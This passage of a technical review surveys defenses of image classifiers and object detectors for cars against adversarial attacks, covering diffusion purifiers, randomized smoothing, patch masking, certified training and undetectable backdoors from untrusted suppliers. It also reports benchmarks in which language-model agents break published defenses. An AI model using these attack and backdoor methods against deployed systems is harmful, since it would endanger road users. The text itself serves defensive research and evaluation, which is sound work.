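| Anti-adversary layer | Changes the image to make the model surer of its first answer | 8 times | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| AID-Purifier | Changes the image until a detector finds it less suspicious | 40 times | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Contrastive purifier | Changes the image to restore patterns typical of natural images | 407 times | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Self-supervised purifier | Changes the image until the model gives similar answers for altered copies | 518 times | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
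| Adaptive denoising purifier | Adds noise and removes it in a few steps | 176 times | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

The anti-adversary layer is the clearest case of masking. It sits in front of an adversarially trained model and alters the image to make the model more confident in its first answer, even if that answer is wrong. The final answer almost never changes, so the layer cannot add real robustness, but the high confidence leaves almost no gradient for an attack to follow. Croce and colleagues used an attack that looks only at the final label, with 10,000 queries, and measured 66.6 percent accuracy both with and without the layer. Attacks calculated on the base model alone reduced accuracy to 63.7 percent in both cases.

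Four of the nine defenses made an already robust model slightly weaker. The adaptive denoising purifier did much better, raising an ordinary model's accuracy under attack from zero to 33.7 percent. This was still less than half the accuracy originally claimed and well below what adversarial training achieved at the time.

Re-tests like these can never prove that a defense works. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack is enough to show that a defense fails, while a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Some researchers have turned to certificates for that reason.

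### DiffPure under stronger attacks

DiffPure has been re-tested more than most added layers. Nie and colleagues first reported 70.64 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Computing an exact gradient through the purifier seemed to require storing every calculation in a long series of denoising steps, which took too much memory, so they estimated the gradient with the adjoint method, which solves a second equation backward.

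The estimate was too rough. Liu and Wei (2025) trace how the figure fell in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* put it at 46.84 percent in 2023, using full gradients averaged over the random numbers, and *ADBM* reported 45.83 percent in 2024. The *ADBM* test saved memory by checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recalculates the rest when the attack needs them. This is slower but gives the exact gradient.

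AutoAttack was a weaker attack than projected gradient descent with averaging when used against diffusion purifiers. A comparison that uses AutoAttack for both kinds of defense therefore overstates the purifiers' robustness.

Du, Hill and Cai (2026) reported the newest re-test in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Accuracy under a strong attack was 45.7 percent when they purified each image once and 42.8 percent when they averaged the classifier's output over 50 purifications. Averaging raised accuracy on clean images from 89.0 to 93.3 percent but lowered it under attack, as voting would. A version of the purifier that works in discrete steps kept only 35.3 percent accuracy under attack.

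Testers can also make an attack look too strong. Du and colleagues warn against counting an attack as successful the first time one random purification fails. They ran an earlier attack whose developers had reported 46.9 percent accuracy for DiffPure. Under Du and colleagues' scoring procedure, accuracy was 55.5 percent with one purification and 61.6 percent with 50.

DiffPure scores about 45 percent, below the 53.4 percent average for adversarially trained models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, but it is still far better than no defense.

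*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes tests in which the attacker knows the purifier's random numbers in advance. Liu and Wei report that accuracy then falls to 16.8 percent. These tests are too harsh to measure security, because a real attacker would not know numbers that the car draws afresh for each frame. The result still suggests that much of the protection comes from unpredictability and only a smaller part from removing the attack.

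Liu and Wei's own measurements support this. On CIFAR-10, the average l2 distance between an attacked image and the clean original was about 1.08 before purification and 3.64 after, so the purifier was not restoring the original. But with the random numbers fixed, it did make altered versions of an image more alike, shrinking a cloud of them from a radius of 1.00 to 0.24. Purifiers that shrank the differences more were also more robust, which is evidence of some real protection.

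Varying the random numbers affected the output about 170 times as much as the changes to the image did. Liu and Wei conclude that averaging cannot fully remove the masking this causes. If they are right, a better attack could reduce DiffPure's accuracy to below 45 percent without knowing the random numbers.

### DiffBreak and a different limit on the attacker

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that an attack on the diffusion model and classifier together in effect targets the diffusion model, which then produces images that the classifier gets wrong. They reject the idea that the diffusion model pulls attacked images back toward natural ones. They blame the defense's high early robustness scores on inaccurate gradients and on tests that purified each image only once.

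They also introduced a low-frequency attack, which changes broad areas of the image gradually, like a soft shadow. A purifier's noise hides fine patterns first, so broad changes may survive it. *TARO* reports that one version of DiffPure scored 0 percent under this attack on CIFAR-10.

That 0 percent can't be compared directly with 70.64 and 45.83 percent, because the threat model is different. The other tests let each pixel value change by at most 8 levels. The low-frequency attack limits how different the image looks, as measured by a neural network that approximates human perception, so some pixel values may change by much more than 8 levels. Adversarial training at 8/255 gives no assurance of robustness under that limit either. To compare the two defenses fairly, someone would have to run the same low-frequency attack on an adversarially trained network. The result still matters to carmakers,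 because people who tamper with a road sign have no reason to keep to 8 levels per pixel.

### Newer purifiers

Wesego and Rooshenas responded with *TARO*, a purifier that adjusts the image repeatedly. It denoises the image at two or three noise levels, to combine the benefits of heavy and light noise, then merges the results into a target and moves the image toward it. One version also uses a model trained on examples of attacks, so its protection depends more on the kind of attack it faces.

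| *TARO* on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy | Two noise levels | Two noise levels plus attack model |
|---|---|---|
| Main test, 8/255, with a shortcut for the gradient | 88.3% | 86.9% |
| AutoAttack through the full process, 128 images | 71.1% | 87.5% |
| Low-frequency attack, 64 images | – | 90.1% |

If these figures hold up, *TARO* is a strong answer to the critics. The best adversarially trained model on the leaderboard scores about 75 percent. But the main test approximates the gradient, and approximate gradients were the reason DiffPure looked so good. The simpler version lost 17 points when the attack targeted the full process. The samples are also small. With 128 images, chance alone could move a score of 71 percent by about 8 points either way. The developers ran all these tests themselves, and outside re-tests of earlier purifiers usually gave lower figures.

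*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (November 2026), a study of purifiers for AI agents that read web pages, shows how developers now check their attacks. Running the attack longer and restarting it lowered accuracy by 2.5 points for one purifier and 15 for another, so the original attack on the second had stopped too early. The study also tested changes of up to 128 levels, enough to turn any page almost uniformly gray, and the purifiers still scored 30 and 35 percent. That may be a sign of gradient masking, although this check used only ten pages and an agent might sometimes choose correctly by chance.

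Compressing an image is another way to purify it. Lossy compressors discard fine detail, which may include the attack, and some newer ones add realistic invented texture in its place. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) attacked several compressors placed in front of an ordinary ImageNet classifier. At an attack budget of 4/255, accuracy was 5.2 percent with JPEG. With a compressor called MRIC, it was 26.7 percent at a low-realism setting and 39.0 percent at a high one.

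Randomness can't explain this result, because these compressors don't use any. Räber and colleagues also tried approximating the compressor with a network that has usable gradients, and concluded that gradient masking was not the cause. This is some of the better evidence that an added layer can offer real resistance, though the resistance is modest. MRIC's accuracy fell to 21.1 percent at 8/255 and 6.4 percent at 16/255, and even the 39.0 percent is below the average for adversarially trained ImageNet models at the same budget. Most of the attacks took only ten steps, so longer attacks might lower the figures further.

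Keeping a purifier secret may not help much. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built attacks using one diffusion purifier and tried them unchanged on others, including filters and compressors. At a perturbation size of 4/255, the attacks succeeded 80.4 percent of the time on average. The attacker knew the classifier, which was the same in every system, but had no access to the purifier under attack. This weakens the argument of Khalili and colleagues that a realistic attacker would know too little to defeat an added layer. Adversarially trained networks also shared weaknesses, though Wang, Zheng and colleagues call the danger already severe only for purifiers.

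### Is detection easier than classification?

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, with unlimited computing time, rejecting attacked images is easier than classifying them correctly by only a factor of two in the perturbation budget.

Suppose a detector is robust at 8/255 for a picture of a stop sign. It accepts the clean picture and labels it "stop". If an attacker changes the picture by up to 8 levels per pixel value, the detector either still labels it "stop" or rejects it. The proof turns this detector into a classifier that always gives the right answer for changes of up to 4 levels:

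1. Run the detector on the attacked picture. If the detector accepts it, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects it, search all pictures within 4 levels of the attacked one until the detector accepts one, and use that label.

Every picture in the search is within 4 levels of the attacked picture, which is within 4 levels of the clean one. Every picture in the search is therefore within 8 levels of the clean picture, and the detector never accepts a wrong label within that distance. The search always finds a picture the detector accepts, because the clean picture is within 4 levels of the attacked one and the detector accepts it.

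Nobody could run this classifier by brute force, because each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine levels within that range, so the number of images to search has more than 2,900 digits. The theorem is more useful for checking whether a claim is plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75 percent robust accuracy at an l2 budget of 2.9. By the theorem, that would yield a slow classifier with the same robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30 percent. Tramèr checked 14 published detectors, and the results for 12 implied similar breakthroughs that their developers had never claimed. Most of the developers had tested only against fixed attacks, not adaptive ones.

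The theorem does not prove those results false, because a good detector might run quickly even if the matching classifier would be impractically slow. Tramèr doubts that this explains the gap, because robust classifiers seem to be limited more by data than by computing power, and the construction needs no extra data. Certified results fit the theorem closely. One method certified 39 percent of CIFAR-10 images for classification at 4/255, and another certified 37 percent for detection at 8/255.

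The theorem also leaves detectors two useful advantages. A detector may withstand changes twice as large as a classifier can, and a fast detector may exist where no fast classifier does. The proof doesn't cover adversarial patches, because it needs a measure of distance in which the combined size of two changes can't exceed the sum of their sizes, and the usual measure of patch size lacks that property. The theorem also isn't a reason to avoid checking a camera with lidar, since the classifier whose existence it implies would have the lidar data too.

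### Attacks by AI agents

Adaptive attacks have so far required expert work, which might deter someone from studying the layer added to one model of car. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents built on language models could do that work. The benchmark contains 51 working implementations of published defenses, including purifiers, detectors and adversarially trained models. An agent received a defense's code and 1,000 images, and succeeded if it cut the model's accuracy to less than half its normal level.

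In March 2025, the best agent, running on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, broke 11 of the 51 defenses, or about 21 percent. It got 31 to run in the required form and obtained gradients for 22, but many of those gradients were useless, and it never managed to fix the masked ones. Messy code was a large part of the difficulty. On 24 defenses rewritten as clear teaching exercises, another agent succeeded 75 percent of the time. No agent broke any of the 16 defenses written for an outdated version of the TensorFlow software library.

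The later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports that a group of agents broke 37 percent of the real implementations and 87 percent of the exercises. A defense that survived is not necessarily robust, since the agents may have failed to run its code. Language models have improved a great deal since then, so current agents would probably do better. The attempts in the March version cost about 50 cents to four dollars per defense. At that price, a carmaker could have agents attack every new version of a layer before releasing it, and an attacker with a copy of the software could do the same afterwards.

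## What can be proved once a layer is added to a finished model

Stronger attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of most added layers, but no attack within the stated budget can invalidate a certificate. Some added layers can provide a certificate for a model that was not trained to resist attacks.

### Voting on noisy copies

Randomized smoothing adds different random noise to each of many copies of an image, runs the classifier on them and returns the most common label. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter worked out exactly how large an attack this vote can withstand in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019). The noise follows a bell curve, and the engineer chooses its standard deviation, σ. With σ = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, the noise typically shifts each pixel value by 64 levels out of 256.

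Let p be the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. No attack with an l2 size below

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

can then change the result of the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a share of the bell curve into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.99 it gives 2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the certified radius R is 0.58. For p = 0.9 the radius is 0.32, and for p = 0.5 it is zero.

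The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centered on the original image, and an attack moves the cloud without changing its shape. Suppose 99 percent of the cloud gets the label "stop". In the worst case, a flat boundary lies directly in the attack's path, 2.33 standard deviations from the center, and every point beyond it gets another label. An attack of size 0.5 moves the cloud two standard deviations toward the boundary. The center is still 0.33 standard deviations short of it, so 63 percent of the copies still get the label "stop". To change the majority label, an attack has to move the center across the boundary, which takes a size of at least 0.58. Cohen and colleagues proved that no other arrangement of labels is worse, and that no larger radius can ever be proved from p, the share of the cloud with the majority label, alone.

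The proof makes no assumption about how the classifier works, so gradient masking cannot invalidate it, and it holds even if the attacker knows every weight. The random numbers must be unpredictable, so the car should draw new ones for each frame.

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large neural network, so engineers estimate it, which makes the certificate a statistical guarantee. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to guess the winning label and another 100,000 to find a lower bound on p, with at most a 0.1 percent chance of certifying too large a radius.

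The number of copies also limits the radius. At σ = 0.25, even if every copy gets the same label, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95 with 100,000 copies, 0.62 with 1,000 and 0.38 with 100. With 1,000 copies, a radius of 0.58 can be certified only if at most one copy gets a different label.

### The size of the certified changes

Researchers often report certified accuracy at an l2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, this budget allows each value to change by about a third of a gray level. Image files store only whole levels, so an attacker could change about one value in nine by one level. The same budget would also allow the attacker to change 100 values by about 13 levels each.

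The usual l-infinity attack on ImageNet can change every pixel value by up to 4 levels, which amounts to an l2 change of up to 6.1. This is twelve times the l2 radius of 0.5, so certified accuracy at that radius is not comparable with the 46.7 percent average for adversarially trained ImageNet models in *VanillaBench*.

Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images tolerate more noise, which allows a larger certified radius. If an image is four times as wide and as high, averaging each block of 16 pixels reduces the noise to a quarter. But the attacker also has 16 times as many values to change, so the certified change per value stays about the same. In addition, a distant road sign fills only a small part of a camera frame, however large the frame is.

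### The cost of voting

Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a desktop graphics card. Engineers can certify test images in advance, so the car only has to classify noisy copies of each frame and take the majority answer. With 1,000 copies per frame and 30 frames a second, that still requires 30,000 passes through the network every second. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues measured 0.15 seconds per image, during which the camera records four or five new frames.

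The system abstains when the leading label is not far enough ahead in the vote, and it also does this more often with fewer copies. It abstained on 12 percent of ordinary ImageNet pictures with 100 copies, 4 percent with 1,000 and 1 percent with 10,000.

The certificate makes a wrong answer very unlikely, but an attacker can still make the system abstain without exceeding the certified radius. In the stop sign example, an attack of size 0.5 could reduce the share of copies labeled "stop" to 63 percent. That is a clear majority among 1,000 copies, but with only 100, the system needs 67 matching votes to keep the chance of a wrong answer below 0.1 percent, so it would usually abstain and leave the car without an answer.

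### Certifying a model without retraining it

Smoothing works only if the classifier can recognize noisy pictures, which ordinary training does not teach it to do. At σ = 0.25, the noise added to an ImageNet picture has an l2 size of about 97, almost 200 times the budget of 0.5. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) applied smoothing to an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier. The vote was right on only 12 percent of clean images, and certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5 was 4 percent.

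Cohen and colleagues had avoided this problem by training their classifier on noisy images, so their method partly builds robustness in during training. Salman and colleagues left the classifier unchanged and trained a denoiser, a network that removes noise from each copy before the classifier receives it.

A denoiser resembles a purifier but has an easier task, because it only has to remove noise that the system added and doesn't need to find or erase the attack. If the denoiser works badly, the model labels fewer copies correctly and the certified radius shrinks, but the proof remains valid.

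Salman and colleagues first trained the denoiser to reproduce the original picture. They got better certificates by also training it to preserve the classifier's label for the clean picture, although the denoised pictures looked stranger to people. This second step requires the classifier's gradients, so when they treated the classifier as a black box, they used other classifiers as substitutes. Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 33 percent with access to the classifier's gradients and 31 percent with substitutes.

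The method also gave commercial image-recognition services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai higher certified accuracy than they had without a denoiser, and it required no knowledge of the models inside. The test was small, with 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each. The certificate applies only to queries that go through the added layer, so anyone who queries the service directly still gets the unprotected model.

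Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, got much better results without training anything. They used an existing diffusion model, the type of image generator that DiffPure also uses, as the denoiser. They picked the diffusion stage whose noise matches that used for smoothing, and the model estimated the clean picture in a single step.

DiffPure removes noise in many small steps, but a single step worked better here. Each small step also adds new noise, and the model can fill in realistic details that were not in the original image. A single step leaves the image blurry but mostly faithful to the original.

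The table compares these methods on ImageNet. Clean accuracy is for the noise level used at a radius of 0.5.

| Method | Classifier trained for smoothing? | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | Yes | 67% | 49% | 37% | 12% |
| Salman and colleagues, with access to the classifier | No | 60% | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | No | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
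| Best earlier result at each radius | Yes | – | 57.0% | 44.6% | 23.4% |

For small attacks, an added layer made from existing parts beat every earlier classifier trained for smoothing. It did worse at a radius of 3, which requires heavy noise. Carlini and colleagues suspect that, under that much noise, the diffusion model fills in features of the wrong class.

Part of the advantage came from size and data. The two networks together have 857 million parameters, and the classifier had learned from a larger collection of images. When Carlini and colleagues replaced their CIFAR-10 classifier with one trained only on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 fell from 63.0 to 55.7 percent. The best earlier method without extra data had reached 60.4 percent. Briefly training the replacement on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8 percent, which made up for the missing data.

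The system is far too slow for a car. Carlini and colleagues report 1.5 seconds per image on an A100, a data-center graphics processor. At that rate, processing 100 noisy copies of one frame would take two and a half minutes.

A newer multi-step denoising procedure that adds no random noise between steps raised one CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on very noisy pictures from 35.8 to 53.8 percent, but it needs 35 passes through the diffusion model for each noisy copy of a picture. *DiffSmooth* (2023) combines diffusion denoising with classifiers trained for smoothing and reports higher certified robustness than eight earlier methods. *Beyond Classification* (2025) extends the evaluation of denoised smoothing to other vision tasks.

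### Covering a patch

An l2 certificate is of little use against a sticker. A sticker that covers 2 percent of an ImageNet picture covers 3,072 values, and changing each by half its range makes an l2 change of about 28, more than 50 times the budget of 0.5.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) adds a layer that defends against patch attacks. It covers parts of the picture with blank squares, or masks, and compares the classifier's answers. For a patch of up to 32 by 32 pixels, the standard setting uses 36 masks of 64 by 64 pixels, in six rows of six. The masks overlap enough that at least one covers the whole patch, wherever it is.

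The system then works as follows:

1. Classify the picture behind each of the 36 masks. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. If they don't agree, take each mask that gave a minority answer, leave it in place and add a second mask in each of the 36 positions. If all 36 new answers match the minority answer, return it.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

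Suppose a sticker makes the classifier label a stop sign "speed limit". For 34 of the masks, the label is still "speed limit". One mask covers the sticker, so the label becomes "stop", and another happens to change it to "yield".

The system tests both minority answers. In the "stop" test, the first mask already covers the sticker, so the answer stays "stop" wherever the second mask goes, and "stop" passes. In the "yield" test, one of the second masks covers the sticker and the answer changes to "stop", so "yield" fails and the system returns "stop".

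To certify a test image, engineers check that the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks. If it does, no patch of the assumed size can cause a wrong answer. When a mask covers the patch, the attacked image is identical to the clean image under the same mask, so the attacker cannot influence the answer.

This rules out a wrong answer at each step. At least one of the first 36 answers is correct, because one mask covers the patch. A wrong minority answer fails the second step, because one of the second masks covers the patch and gives the correct label. If the majority is wrong, the mask that covers the patch gives a correct minority answer, which passes the second step, so the system never reaches the third.

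The guarantee is deterministic because, unlike smoothing, this method uses no random numbers and engineers can check every pair of masks. It holds for any classifier that always gives the same answer for the same picture, because the proof uses only the classifier's answers. But engineers can certify only labeled test images. A frame from a car's camera may already contain a patch and has no label, so the system cannot check whether the guarantee applies to it.

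### How well double masking works

The best ImageNet results came from protecting a ViT classifier without retraining it. The protected model reached 83.6 percent accuracy on clean images, compared with 84.8 percent for the classifier alone. Its certified accuracy against a patch covering 2 percent of the image was 59.4 percent. The best earlier certified defense against patches had reached 26.0 percent certified accuracy and 54.6 percent accuracy on clean images.

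Xiang and colleagues also trained the classifiers on partly covered pictures. The next table shows how this changed certified accuracy.

| Classifier and images | Patch size | Ordinary training | Training on covered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, ImageNet | 2% | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 2% | 41.6% | 53.0% |
| ViT, CIFAR-10 | 2.4% | 77.5% | 89.1% |
| ViT, house numbers | 2.4% | 18.4% | 71.7% |
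| ResNet, house numbers | 2.4% | 0.9% | 65.3% |

The house numbers are the closest of these to speed limit signs. A mask can easily hide the stroke that distinguishes a 3 from an 8, so adding this layer to an ordinary digit classifier achieves little. The same layer works much better with some extra training. This is a good argument for combining the two approaches, although the extra training used only blank squares, not attacks.

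In a test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, the protected ViT was 77.2 percent accurate under a patch attack at one random location and 69.9 percent accurate under a stronger attack that tried ten locations. Both figures are above the certified accuracy of 63.6 percent, which is guaranteed against any patch within the limits.

The guarantee is narrow because it covers only patches up to a maximum size that the engineer has to assume. Assuming a larger maximum lowers certified accuracy, which was 46.1 percent for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels and 20.5 percent for one of 112 by 112 pixels, a quarter of the picture.

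Patches of other shapes, or more than one patch, require more masks. On a sample of 500 pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2 percent for a single square covering 1 percent of the picture, 49.8 percent for any rectangle of the same area, and 45.8 percent for two such squares. Eykholt and colleagues used several black and white stickers on their stop sign, so a certificate for one small patch would not have covered their attack.

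The method is also slow. With 36 masks, it took 672 milliseconds per picture on one desktop graphics card, compared with about 17 for the classifier alone. A car traveling at 30 miles an hour covers about 30 feet in 672 milliseconds. Using only four masks cut the time to 79 milliseconds but also lowered certified accuracy to 44.3 percent.

An attacker who cannot change the answer may still delay it. Every minority answer in the first round triggers up to 36 more passes, so the worst case is 1,296 passes per picture. Xiang and colleagues describe a faster version that compares masks giving different labels, two at a time, until only one label is left. It has the same certified accuracy and needs far fewer passes in the worst case, but it is slightly less accurate on clean images.

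*PatchCURE* (2023) also aims to reduce the computation, and can apply the masks to a network's internal signals instead of the picture. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends double masking to classifiers that give one picture several labels, and still describes PatchCleanser as the best certified patch defense for single-label classifiers.

### Certifying an object detector

A car also has to find the objects in a scene, and a patch can make an object detector miss one. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) adapts masking to this problem. It draws 30 vertical and 30 horizontal lines across the picture. For each line, it runs the detector twice, covering a different side each time, which makes 120 partly covered pictures.

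Wherever the patch is, some of the lines miss it, and covering the side that contains the patch removes the attacker's influence. The engineer needs a patch size only to calculate certified results, whereas PatchCleanser requires the engineer to assume one in advance.

The system then has to remove duplicates, because the detector finds most objects many times. It first runs the detector on the whole picture, then drops any box from a partly covered picture if more than 60 percent of that box lies inside a whole-picture box with the same label. It merges the remaining boxes and adds them to the output.

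An attacker might try to exploit this step by creating a false box that makes the system drop a correct one. Suppose a pedestrian fills 1,000 pixels, and with the patch covered the detector finds a box around 500 of them. A false box can remove the correct one only by covering more than 300 of those 500 pixels, so it would still mark at least 30 percent of the pedestrian with the correct label.

The table shows the share of objects that Xiang and colleagues could certify against one square patch covering 1 percent of the picture. They used two detectors, YOLOR and Swin, and two collections of everyday photographs, VOC and COCO.

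| Position of the patch | VOC, YOLOR | VOC, Swin | COCO, YOLOR | COCO, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far from the object | 58.9% | 68.0% | 41.5% | 34.9% |
| Close to the object | 46.7% | 55.2% | 28.8% | 24.8% |
| On the object | 18.0% | 22.5% | 15.5% | 11.7% |

Without an attack, the detectors in these tests found only 80 percent of the objects in VOC and 60 percent of those in COCO. The protection lowered the usual measure of detection quality on clean pictures by about one point.

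The guarantee is weakest for patches on the object itself, the case that matters most to carmakers because an attacker would probably put a sticker directly on the sign. In the table's certificates, an object also counts as detected if the output covers any part of it, however small. If the output has to cover a larger part, the results for patches on the object fall sharply. A box around a pedestrian's foot might still make a car brake, but it would be a poor guide to where the person is.

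The certificates apply only to attacks that hide objects. Because the system keeps boxes found in any of the partly covered pictures, a patch might still make it detect objects that don't exist, causing the car to brake for no reason.

Running the detector on 120 extra pictures takes a lot of computing power, although several processors can share the work, as with PatchCleanser. With eight graphics processors and other improvements, the system took 40 milliseconds per picture, or 25 pictures a second. That is close to the frame rate of a car's camera but requires far more hardware than most cars carry.

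### Models from an untrusted supplier

These methods assume that the attacker changes the picture, but a carmaker that buys its vision model also has to consider that the supplier may be dishonest. The supplier could plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give a wrong answer when the input contains a secret signal. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that a buyer may be unable to detect one.

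One of their methods uses digital signatures to add a backdoor to any model. A digital signature is a string of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature, so a buyer who can only send the model inputs and read its answers would have to forge one to trigger the backdoor. The proof assumes that forgery is practically impossible, as do the systems that protect software updates. The buyer's accuracy tests would therefore give the same results as for a model without the backdoor.

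A buyer who can read the model's code might find the signature check. In the other method, the supplier uses the agreed training procedure and data but tampers with the random numbers used in training. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no practical test can detect this, even with access to the model's architecture, weights and training data. The proof applies only to a simpler type of model, which calculates randomly chosen features and learns how much weight to give each one. The deep networks in cars are not of this type, so a thorough inspection might still find a backdoor in them.

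Added layers can help against a backdoor in the base model, because the proofs for smoothing and double masking hold for any base model. Suppose the backdoor's secret signal is a 512-bit signature, stored by changing 512 pixel values by at most one level each. The l2 change is then at most 0.09, so the signal cannot change the result of the smoothing vote on a picture with a certified radius of 0.5. Similarly, a certificate from double masking covers a signal printed on a small sticker.

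The buyer still has to trust the software that adds the noise or masks and counts the votes. The supplier must also be unable to change the model after the tests. Neither proof covers a larger signal, such as a particular pattern across a whole sign.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that a buyer can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. The technique draws on random self-reducibility, a property of problems in which the answer for one input can be worked out from answers for random inputs.

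A simple example is a model that should multiply a number by three, using numbers that wrap around like the hours on a clock. To get the answer for x, the buyer picks a random number r, runs the model on x + r and on r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each input is random by itself, so a secret signal in x never reaches the model. If the model is right for 99 percent of all numbers, both answers are right at least 98 percent of the time. The buyer can repeat the process with new random numbers and take the most common result.

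This defense needs only the model's answers, so it could work with a sealed component. It depends on a pattern in the correct answers, which the supplier cannot change. Adding two photographs of road scenes does not produce a third whose label follows from theirs. Road scenes do have a weaker regularity that smoothing and double masking already use: a stop sign usually still looks like one under moderate noise or with a small part covered.

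## What can be proved about a model trained to be provable

Smoothing and masking use only the base model's outputs, so they have to run it dozens or thousands of times to prove anything about one image. A developer who controls the training can instead produce a network whose internal computations are easy to analyze, and a proof may then take only one or two passes. This training usually lowers accuracy, and the proofs still cover only small changes to the image.

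### Following ranges through a network

Interval bound propagation replaces each number in a network's calculation with a range that is certain to contain it. Take a tiny network with two inputs. The attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.9 to 1.1 and x₂ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The network calculates

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), output = h₂ − h₁.

ReLU, a standard step in image networks, keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero.

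The difference x₁ − x₂ is at least 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and at most 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7, so h₁ lies in [0.3, 0.7]. By the same reasoning, h₂ lies in [1.3, 1.7]. The output is therefore at least 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and at most 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

The range [0.6, 1.4] is correct but too wide. ReLU changes nothing here because its inputs are always positive, so the output is (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which lies in [0.8, 1.2]. An output of 0.6 would require x₁ to be 0.9 in one part of the calculation and 1.1 in another. Interval arithmetic allows this because it ignores dependencies between values, as *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains. The error grows with depth because later layers are computed from ranges that are already too wide.

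Suppose the next layer calculates (h₂ + h₁)/2 and (h₂ − h₁)/2. This gives back x₁ and x₂ exactly, so the true ranges are the same as at the start. The calculated ranges, however, double in width each time the network repeats these two layers:

| Value | True range | Calculated after one round | Calculated after two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | [0.9, 1.1] | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.6, 1.4] |
| x₂ | [0.4, 0.6] | [0.3, 0.7] | [0.1, 0.9] |

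Suppose the network outputs "stop" whenever the first value is larger than the second. After one round, the ranges are enough to prove that the output stays "stop" under any allowed attack. After two rounds, the ranges overlap and the proof fails, even though no allowed attack can change the output.

### Training against the bounds

How much the ranges widen depends on the weights. In the example, x₁ affects the output with a weight of +1 through h₂ and −1 through h₁. These effects cancel, but interval arithmetic adds their sizes and gets 2 instead of 0. A network computing 2 × ReLU(x₂) would give the same output for these inputs, and its calculated range would be exactly [0.8, 1.2]. Training can therefore make proofs easier by favoring weights that do not rely on cancellation. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably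 Robust Models*, found that networks adapt in this way, which tightens bounds that are weak for most networks.

In certified training, the program sends the whole range of allowed changes to each training image through the network and gets a range for every category's score. It then checks the worst case, in which the correct category gets its lowest possible score and every other category gets its highest. If "stop" lies in [2.0, 3.0] and "speed limit" in [0.5, 1.5], "stop" wins in the worst case, and the network has a certificate for that image. If "speed limit" could reach 2.4, the program treats the answer as wrong and adjusts the weights.

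The attack used in adversarial training may miss the most damaging change, so *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes this training as reducing a lower bound on the worst-case error. Certified training instead reduces an upper bound, which may include score combinations that no real image can produce. This makes the training stricter than it needs to be.

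Calculating the ranges takes only two passes through the network, according to *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2019). Developers start with ordinary training, then gradually widen the ranges and give the worst case more weight. But a schedule that works for one set of images may fail for another.

Surprisingly, training with tighter bounds has consistently produced worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite one explanation, that tighter bounds make the training error change more abruptly as the weights change, which makes good weights harder to find.

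Networks trained only on interval bounds lose a lot of clean accuracy, so newer methods mix in adversarial training. One of them, SABR, finds an attacked image and sends a small range around it through the network instead of the full range. Another, MTL-IBP, adds the two kinds of error together:

α × interval error + (1 − α) × error on an attacked image.

A larger α makes proofs easier but usually lowers clean accuracy. Measured robustness can help produce provable robustness. Melis and colleagues use an adversarially trained network as a teacher and train a second network to give the teacher's answers, even on attacked images, while keeping its own interval error low.

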